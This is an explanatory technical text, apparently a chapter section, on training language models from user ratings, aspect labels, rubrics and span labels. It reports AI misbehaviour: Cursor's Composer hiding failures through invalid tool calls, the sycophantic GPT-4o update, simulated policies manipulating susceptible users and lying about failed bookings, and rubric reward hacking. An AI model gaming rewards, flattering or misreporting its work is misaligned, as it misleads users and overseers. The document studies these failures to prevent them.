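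The difference between the two policies trained on comparisons shows the effect of the loss. The difference between the two KTO policies shows the effect of the labels, including any benefit from covering more prompts. The choice of format depends on how the DPO policy trained on comparisons performs against the KTO policy trained on separate marks. With 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the win rate is between 45% and 55%, and neither policy makes clearly more serious errors, the team can choose the format that is easier to keep collecting.

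## Using ratings that users give in a deployed product

A company with a popular product can collect unpaired labels without paying annotators by letting users click thumbs up or thumbs down. These labels come from the people the product serves and cover the questions they actually ask.

User ratings differ from paid annotation in four ways. Users choose whether to rate a response, whereas annotators label every item they receive. Users judge at once, often before they have acted on the answer. They rarely check facts, and many asked because they didn't know the answer. They also rate their own conversations, which may have revealed their opinions and mood to the model.

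### Who clicks

Suppose users are satisfied with 8,000 of 10,000 responses. If they rate 1% of those responses and 5% of the rest, the company receives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. About 56% of the labels are negative, although users were dissatisfied with only 20% of the responses. The distortion can be larger in practice. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployment where estimated quality was 34% based on the clicks and 83% after correction.

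The clicks can't show how large the correction should be, because very different situations produce the same 80 and 100 clicks:

| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% |

A team can choose between these rows only if it knows $k$, the dissatisfied users' click rate divided by the satisfied users' click rate. Then

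$$\frac{\text{satisfied users}}{\text{dissatisfied users}} = k \times \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}}.$$

With $k = 5$, the ratio is $5 \times 80/100 = 4$, so 80% of users are satisfied.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested corrections of this kind on simulated clicks, treating GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback responses as the truth. The raw average of the clicks was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about click rates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points, while a model with approximate click rates for each topic was wrong by 4 to 13. They say a company can get the necessary figures from its own feedback channel, but it can't work out $k$ from click counts. In the example, thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by 1.25 to 1, while $k$ is 5. It is safer to have annotators judge a random sample of conversations, including those without clicks.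 With 400 judgements, the standard error for the share of good responses is about two points.

### Why class weights leave the bias within each class

Class weights like those in KTO can restore the balance between good and bad labels, but they multiply every thumbs-up by the same number. Suppose half of the satisfied users had a friendly chat and 1.8% of them click thumbs-up, while the other half got a factual answer and only 0.2% of them do. Then 90% of the thumbs-up come from chats, whatever the class weight.

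Negative ratings have their own bias. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from users' replies in real conversations, notes that users often react negatively even when a model correctly refuses a request. A response with an error that nobody notices gets no thumbs-down and may get a thumbs-up, and weights can't correct that wrong label.

The chance of a thumbs-up is the product of two factors:

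$$P(\text{thumbs-up}\mid x,y) = P(\text{satisfied}\mid x,y)\times P(\text{click}\mid \text{satisfied},x,y).$$

A reward model that predicts thumbs-up learns the probability that a user likes a response multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it gives a thumbs-up, so a policy can raise its reward by increasing either one. Correcting for this requires dividing by the second probability, which differs between responses and is usually unknown. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that a missing rating isn't a negative label, because a satisfied user may not leave one.

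### Training on live users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers used a million training examples, raising the share of hearts to 10% and labelling every message without a heart as negative.

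They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on the heart prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
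| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and part of it came from saying goodbye. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations that the user hadn't finished, and repeatedly said goodbye when a prompt was unclear. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

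The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, and filtering the data with a safety classifier barely helped. It was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. It did predict how often users would click the heart, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for ten earlier models and the rates at which those models received hearts in deployment. None of those models had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a policy is optimising it.

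A later Meta project used clicks more cautiously. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found four problems with models that predict users' reactions:

- Users often skip a clarifying question and click on the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured wordy answers over questions.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
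- The ratio of positive to negative labels differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score the type of conversation instead of the response.
- The models relied too much on signs of satisfaction in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues therefore judged these models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. They used the models only to help select responses for imitation training, and kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward.

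Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains directly on live reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that can release a new version of the company's Composer model every five hours. In a test on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned two exploits. The training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer then learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward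 after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

Meta's thumbs-up data discouraged clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many. A team therefore can't assume it knows in advance which way a user signal will push a behaviour. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make exploits easier to catch, because people trying to get work done complain when the model cheats. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but users are less likely to complain about flattery.

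### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

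The checks before launch missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users in the trial were also more likely to return daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and released the update because users liked it.

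It is unclear how much of this the thumbs-based reward caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams attributed the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part, and it gives no results for the same update without the new reward. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, and that version predated the reward. The thumbs ratings therefore probably made an existing problem worse.

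### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

A few months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced much more harmful behaviour in simulations (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations as good and the lowest-rated as bad, trained Llama on these labels with KTO, and repeated the process.

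The policy learned different behaviours in four settings:

| Setting | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Users want support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| A booking tool fails, but users can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk users out of the trip |
| Users are unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Users ask about politics and reveal their views | To agree, even with extreme views |

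These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Early tests with a different training method gave similar results, so the cause wasn't KTO alone.

In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The small share offers little protection because the policy can keep every user's approval by encouraging only those who reward it.

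Two countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of users if their approval is easy to win. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward this behaviour, so the results don't measure how common it would be in a real product.

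### Would pairwise votes by the same users help?

Pairwise votes would remove some of these distortions, but probably not the flattery. A comparison cancels any effect that depends only on the prompt, including the mood set by earlier turns, because both responses continue the same conversation. But one response can be more flattering than the other, so the effect of flattery doesn't cancel.

| Cause of the distortion | Do users' pairwise votes remove it? |
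|---|---|
| Some topics attract more positive clicks | Yes, within each pair, though topics with more votes still supply more data |
| Earlier turns put the user in a good mood | Largely |
| Users enjoy flattery | No |
| Users don't notice an error | No |
| Users judge before they see the consequences | No |

The history of GPT-4o supports this. A Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, says that OpenAI trained the model on the choices users made between two responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Some staff warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. Side-by-side preferences were also among the measures that failed to stop the April update. None of these accounts compares a policy trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with one trained on the same users' pairwise votes,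 so the size of any benefit from pairs is unknown.

Having annotators instead of users give the labels should help more. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. This protection disappears if annotators rate their own chats with the model, and it is incomplete even when they don't. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions.

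The timing of ratings also matters. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Delaying a rating helps if the delay exposes a fault. For example, a user who rates a booking after the trip will know whether the ticket existed. Counting return visits is a poor substitute for delayed ratings, since users also returned more often to the sycophantic version.

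Users' written replies are another alternative to clicks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on these replies and on users' conversation histories. A reply can explain what was wrong, but it comes from the same person at nearly the same time as a click would.

### Safeguards

A company that trains on user ratings needs a sycophancy test that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased. The company could ask the model to assess the claim that the Moon causes leap years, presenting it once as the user's own theory and once as a stranger's. The model should give the same verdict both times. The test should use conversations like those in the training data, including some with users who seem lonely, gullible or dependent on the chatbot, because general benchmarks can miss harmful behavior. The harmful models in Williams and colleagues' experiments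 often scored about the same as the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The next safeguard is to limit the weight of the signal. Suppose a flattering phrase raises the predicted click score by 2 and lowers the annotators' reward by 0.5. If clicks have a weight of 0.1, the phrase adds only 0.2 to the total reward, which is less than the 0.5 it removes. At a weight of 0.3 it adds 0.6, so training will favour the phrase. A team can find the weight at which this starts to happen by training versions with several weights, including zero, and checking helpfulness, safety, refusals and repeated phrases in each.

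A low weight on the click score can still fail if the policy learns a phrase that raises the score further. Han and colleagues suggest counting the click score only for responses that already score well on helpfulness. Nie and colleagues also limit how often a new version may beat the old one according to the reward model. They now keep this win rate below 65%, after one version won 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user traffic but a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%. That reward model was trained on annotators' comparisons, so the limit is useful for paid labels too.

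A company can also limit what user feedback controls. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, user preferences and measured correctness help train the router that selects which model answers a question. This training can make the router send more questions to a flattering model, but it doesn't change how the models themselves answer.

Finally, expert annotators should audit conversations without seeing the users' ratings. They should review a random sample that includes unrated conversations, which also lets the team estimate $k$. If 2% of conversations contain harmful advice, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them 13% of the time, while a sample of 300 will almost always include at least one. If the harm affects one conversation in a thousand, a sample of 300 will miss it 74% of the time, so the team should add a second sample from sensitive topics and highly rated responses. The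 experts also need the authority to stop a release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good.

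## Labelling separate qualities of a response

Aspect labels rate each quality of a response, such as correctness or tone, separately. An annotator or an AI judge assigns the labels, and the team decides how to combine them into a reward. Separate labels distinguish accuracy from flattery, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two the user liked.

### Defining the aspects

Jiang and colleagues trace the best-known set of qualities, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, but no standard list exists. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a review of 165 papers that together used 204 named qualities, which the reviewers could reduce to 71. Researchers also sometimes applied the same quality in different ways. A team therefore has to write its own definitions, including what each quality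 excludes.

| Aspect | Question for the annotator | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is every factual claim true? | Missing information |
| Helpfulness | Does the response cover what the user asked for? | Factual errors and tone |
| Harmlessness | Could someone come to harm by acting on it? | Whether it answers the question |
| Style | Do the tone and layout suit the user? | Whether the content is true |

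Some faults belong to two aspects. Response F says ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, which is both false and dangerous. The guidelines should specify whether to mark such a fault under both aspects. Otherwise, annotators' labels will differ for reasons unrelated to the response.

*PReMISE* (2026) checks the wording of each criterion in five ways. A criterion should measure one behaviour, contain no contradictions, be answerable from the material the judge has, describe high and low scores concretely, and specify when it applies. For example, "clear and polite" fails because it measures two things, and "the user will come back" fails because a judge cannot tell that from the response.

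### The halo effect

Even with good definitions, an annotator's overall impression of a response can affect every score. An annotator who dislikes a rude answer may also give it a low mark for correctness. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for it in human raters back to Edward Thorndike in 1920.

A high correlation between aspect scores doesn't prove that this has happened, since a good model may do well at everything. In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, Li and Chaturvedi (2026) looked at texts that people had rated high on some aspects and low on others, such as a fluent summary full of errors, because a halo distorts scores most on these texts. Their measure, CorrGap, is the difference between a judge's agreement with people on these texts and on texts of even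 quality. When three language models judged whether news summaries were factually consistent, the gap was 0.12 to 0.22 in correlation. With a method that checked each fact separately, it was 0.05 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

AI judges may be no more prone to the halo effect than people are. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 2,377 student essays. The planned comparison suggested that their halo was at least as strong as trained human raters', but a check that used the same scoring scheme for both found no credible excess. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the halo.

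Separate calls also keep the criteria from affecting each other's verdicts. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the same request. A team using human annotators can get a similar separation by having each person label one aspect for a whole batch.

A team can measure the halo effect in its own data by taking 30 correct, polite responses and making two copies of each, one with a rude closing sentence and one with a false fact. If the false fact lowers the average correctness score by 2 points and the rudeness lowers it by 0.5, annotators are penalizing rudeness a quarter as much as a factual error when they score correctness.

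### Two responses that change places

In the leap-year example, B is correct but doesn't explain the purpose of the extra day, and C explains more but gets a fact wrong. Suppose annotators give B a 5 for correctness and a 2 for completeness, and give C a 3 for correctness and a 5 for completeness. If correctness has weight $w$ and completeness has weight $1-w$, B's total is $2+3w$ and C's is $5-2w$.

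| Weight on correctness | B | C | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | C |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 | B |

Suppose the team had asked only which response was better overall, and half the annotators had a weight of 0.5 in mind and the other half 0.8. The labels would split evenly, and a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn that B and C are equally good. It would learn the same thing if nobody could tell them apart. The aspect labels show that the annotators agree about both qualities and disagree only about their importance. A team building a school encyclopedia can choose a weight of 0.8 and change it later without collecting new labels.

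An overall comparison also says little about any single quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a gap $\Delta$ in one quality affects the overall choice only through $\alpha\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is that quality's weight. The Fisher information about $\Delta$ is therefore

$$I(\Delta) = \alpha^2\,p(1-p).$$

If correctness has a weight of 0.2 in the overall judgment and the responses are nearly equal, a team would need 25 overall comparisons to learn as much about correctness as it would from one comparison on correctness alone.

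Labelling aspects has a smaller advantage for estimating the overall gap. If errors are independent, one comparison on each of five equally weighted aspects estimates the gap with a variance of $5 \times 0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.8$, the same as five independent overall comparisons. The aspect labels require less reading, because one annotator can judge all five aspects after reading the pair once. But if the halo effect gives the errors a correlation of 0.6, the five labels are equivalent to only $5/(1+4\times0.6)$, or about 1.5, independent ones.

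### Turning aspect labels into training

The simplest method is a weighted average of the aspect scores $s_k$:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Reinforcement learning can use this total directly, and for DPO the response with the higher total becomes the preferred response. However, a high score on one aspect can make up for a low score on another, even when no user would accept that trade-off.

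A team can instead train a separate reward model for each aspect and combine their outputs during reinforcement learning. It can then change each aspect's weight without retraining the reward models. It can also use a different label format for each aspect, such as comparisons for tone and marks for correctness. The outputs need a common scale before the team combines them. If style rewards range from −10 to 10 and correctness rewards from −1 to 1, equal weights make style dominate. Dividing each model's output by its standard deviation on the same set of responses makes the spreads equal.

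Where one quality sets a limit, a constraint expresses it better than a weight. Let $R$ be the helpfulness reward, $C$ the cost of harm, and $d$ the highest average cost the team will accept:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

Training replaces the reward with $R - \lambda C$, raising $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lowering it, though never below zero, while the cost is under $d$. At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the team chooses the limit $d$ rather than the weight.

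Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one harmful with a cost of 1 and one harmless with a cost of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, $\beta = 1$, and the harmful one is more helpful by 2. Without a constraint, the best policy gives the harmful response 88% of the time. Limiting this to 10% requires a weight of $\lambda = 4.2$ on the cost. If the helpfulness gap were 4, a fixed weight of 4.2 would result in the harmful response 45% of the time, while enforcing the constraint would raise $\lambda$ to 6.2 and keep the rate at 10%.

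Safe RLHF, a 2023 method from researchers at Peking University, trained a policy this way. Annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The safety labels were needed because comparisons don't set a zero point for harm, so they can't show whether a response is within a limit. The limit applies only to the average cost, so a policy can meet it while concentrating its harmful answers in one topic, such as medicine. Measuring the cost separately for each sensitive topic would reveal this.

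A gate lets the weights depend on the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, sets these weights with a small gating network. The network could put most of the weight on correctness for the warfarin question and on style for a request for a poem. Its only input is the prompt, so the policy can't change the weights through its response. But teams usually train the gating network on overall preferences, so it can learn annotators' biases.

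Some recent systems use stricter rules for serious faults. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed violation cancels the credit a response earned elsewhere. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks responses by hard rules and uses the average score on softer principles only to break ties. Ties occurred in 41–42% of pairs, and the average score was then higher for the preferred response only 58–59% of the time.

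### Fixed aspects, checklists and one overall score

In UltraFeedback, released in 2023, GPT-4 scored responses on four fixed aspects: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. Fixed aspects don't always help. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, models trained on five qualities scored slightly lower than models trained on helpfulness alone. Since 2025, much of the work has moved to criteria written for each prompt, called a rubric or checklist. A checklist for the leap-year question might include whether the response gives the length of the year and explains what the extra day is for.

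*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared all three kinds of label using the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also wrote the checklists after seeing responses of varying quality. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs chosen using each kind of score. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions.

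| Label | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| One overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Four fixed aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists were clearly better for following instructions, where a prompt contains requirements that a judge can check one by one. For general chat, they did about as well as the four fixed aspects. Skywork, a conventional reward model, beat them on both chat tests, scoring 50.3 and 41.5, so the paper's title overstates the results.

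The experiment used the same judge for the overall score and the checklist, but sampled it more for the checklist. The overall score used 25 samples per response, while the checklist used 25 for every item, plus short programs for requirements such as word counts. Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, and training took about three hours. The test would have been fairer if the overall score had used as many samples as the checklist.

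Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, came closer to using equal amounts of computing in each condition. GPT-4o-mini always gave each response a single score from 1 to 10, and the conditions differed only in the information it was given. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others.

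| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| AI-written criteria | 32.0 |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8 |
| AI-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Criteria added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 when the judge or the criteria's author had one. The gain didn't depend on a stronger model supplying medical knowledge, since criteria from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model the same size as the policy, gave a score of 31.9 in a similar run. However, HealthBench grades answers against physicians' checklists, so it favours policies trained on checklists. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, a related version of the method beat overall scoring by at most 7% in relative terms.

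Results from different papers are hard to combine because they depend heavily on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same rubrics with five judges and found that the results varied substantially.

### Cost and overlap

Each added criterion means more judging. One version of *MatrixReward* (2026) compares every pair of eight responses on ten criteria separately, which takes 280 requests per prompt. Putting all the criteria in one request for each pair reduces this to 28 but reintroduces the halo effect.

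A team can save money by judging only the criteria that distinguish the current responses. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion like an exam question, with a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality $z$. The Fisher information about quality is

$$I(z) = a^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P(1-P)}, \qquad u = a(z-b),$$

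where $\phi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and $P$ is the chance of passing. With $a = 1$, a criterion that half the responses pass gives 0.64, and one that 99% pass gives 0.07. Judging only the most informative half of the criteria, their method came within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full list. With full judging it had scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary training, so the saving probably cost most of that gain.

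Criteria also overlap. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had correlations of 0.45 to 0.74, which suggests that they reflect only two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still contributed to the decision to accept or reject a report, so it is worth testing an overlapping criterion before dropping it.

### Choosing the weights

Somebody has to decide how much weight to give correctness relative to completeness, and there may be no right answer. With an overall label, each annotator makes this decision privately. A team that wants to match its annotators' judgments can collect overall comparisons on a few hundred pairs and fit the weights that best predict those comparisons from the aspect scores.

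The exact weights may matter little in a long checklist. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2 to 38.8. Weights matter more when a few aspects conflict, as with B and C. Weighting criteria by how well they separate the current responses can also be risky. If every response omits the warning about bleeding, the criterion for that warning does not separate them, even though it is still the most important one.

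### Policies that satisfy the list and neglect the rest

The most serious objection is that training can raise the checklist score while making answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with a strong judge. Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, they chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding a fault.

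A weak judge makes the problem worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work, the share of newly earned credits that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum. The study kept the criteria, training judge and algorithm the same, and changed only how the verdicts were combined into a reward. It tested Qwen3-4B on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first measures how many case-specific points an answer covers. The second, which physicians wrote and training never used, measures whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

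| Reward | Main decision right | Points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups that count only if every criterion holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Summing the scores for separate criteria rewards an improvement on an easy criterion as much as an equal improvement on a hard one of the same weight. Suppose a policy independently meets three equally weighted criteria with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected sum. If a response is rewarded only when it meets all three criteria, the same increase adds 0.018 for an easy criterion and 0.081 for the hard one, so the policy gains most by improving on the criterion it usually fails.

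For medical answers, grouping recovered about a third of the loss (8.9 points) and overall scoring recovered nearly 40% (10.7 points), but neither reached the untrained model's score for the main decision. In science, neither recovered more than 3.2 points. On writing tasks, however, the weighted sum improved the equivalent score by 16 points. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-written criteria raised the rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795 while responses became 33% shorter, although the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint and to measure the results.

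If a team needs only a total reward, the evidence favours giving the judge the list of criteria and asking for one score, which was also the best method overall in Gunjal and colleagues' tests. Separate marks are still necessary for applying constraints, changing weights and finding out what went wrong.

The list should also include faults to avoid. The checklist researchers added a requirement to answer the request directly and without padding, after early models wrote overviews of an answer instead of giving one. Before training, a team can edit a few hundred responses and rescore them to look for such loopholes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

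### Checking whether an added aspect earns its cost

A pilot on about 300 pairs can show whether a new aspect is worth labelling.

1. Have two people label the new aspect independently, and calculate the correlation between their scores. Then calculate how much of its variance the existing aspects predict. If the correlation is 0.65 and the existing aspects explain 60% of the variance, only about 5% is both new and repeatable.
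2. Ask other annotators which response is better overall. Fit a model that predicts their choices from the existing aspects, and measure its loss on held-out pairs with and without the new aspect.
3. Spend the same number of minutes on second labels for the existing aspects. If these reduce the loss more than the new aspect does, more labels of the old kind are the better purchase.
4. Test rare, serious faults separately. A harmlessness label may hardly improve the average prediction when 1% of responses are harmful, but it is worth keeping if it catches dangerous answers that the other aspects miss.
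5. If the aspect passes, train one policy with it and one without, using the same judge and the same number of judge calls. Have people who haven't seen the criteria compare the answers, and count serious errors in both.

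## Marking the passages or steps that are good or bad

An aspect label can show that an answer contains a factual error, but not which sentence contains it. The training algorithm then has to infer which part of the answer is wrong, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Span and step labels reduce this problem by marking where the error is.

### One false sentence in ten

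Suppose an answer has ten sentences of 20 tokens each, and only the fourth is false. The log-ratio of the answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its sentences:

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} h_i.$$

A loss that uses only the total for an answer weights every sentence equally. If one sentence in ten is false and an annotator marks the whole answer as bad, the update lowers the probability of all ten sentences, including the nine true ones. A span label on the false sentence lets the update target that sentence alone. It also carries more information, because knowing only that one of the ten sentences is false leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which one.

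Whole-response labels can still work because training averages over many answers. Suppose the policy includes the false sentence in half of its answers and the nine true sentences in all of them. If good and bad labels have equal weight, then over 100 answers, training raises the probability of each true sentence about 50 times and lowers it about 50 times, which roughly cancels out. It lowers the probability of the false sentence about 50 times and never raises it. In this case, the main advantage of span labels is that they require less data.

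Averaging doesn't remove every distortion. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being false, a ten-sentence answer is entirely true 60% of the time and a five-sentence answer 77% of the time. Marking an answer as bad whenever it contains an error therefore teaches the policy to write less. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that false tokens made up only 2.77% of a small model's average answer to financial questions, yet 94.7% of groups of eight answers included at least one with a false claim.

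### From a marked passage to an update

Training can use span labels as rewards at the end of a passage, as weights on tokens, or as edits that create new preference pairs. The table shows how each method acts on the ten-sentence answer.

| Training signal | Sentences 1–3 | Sentence 4 (false) | Sentences 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad mark on the whole answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward of −1 at the end of sentence 4 | −0.02 to −0.36 | −0.38 to −1 | 0 |
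| Weight of −1 on the tokens of sentence 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Pair made by correcting sentence 4 | 0 | Old wording down, new wording up | Close to 0 |

Rewards placed at particular points in a response suit reinforcement learning. The algorithm passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens, here shrinking it by 5% per token. (The figures leave out the expected reward, which the algorithm normally subtracts.) Penalizing earlier sentences somewhat can be reasonable, since they may have led the model into a claim it couldn't complete correctly.

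Token weights also work in direct losses. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, used a model to label each sentence as true or false, then dropped the false sentences of the winner and the true sentences of the loser from the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{\text{true } s\,\in\,y_w} h_\theta(s) \;-\; \beta\sum_{\text{false } s\,\in\,y_l} h_\theta(s)\Big)$$

Here $h_\theta(s)$ is the log-ratio of sentence $s$. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of true sentences on unseen questions rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with the mask. The model that labelled the training data also graded these answers. With a separate grader, the scores were 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%, so the mask improved on ordinary DPO by only about two points.

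Even with masking, the policy said less. When Gu and colleagues tested it on biographies, a kind of question it wasn't trained on, the share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. But the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, because the policy stated far fewer facts overall.

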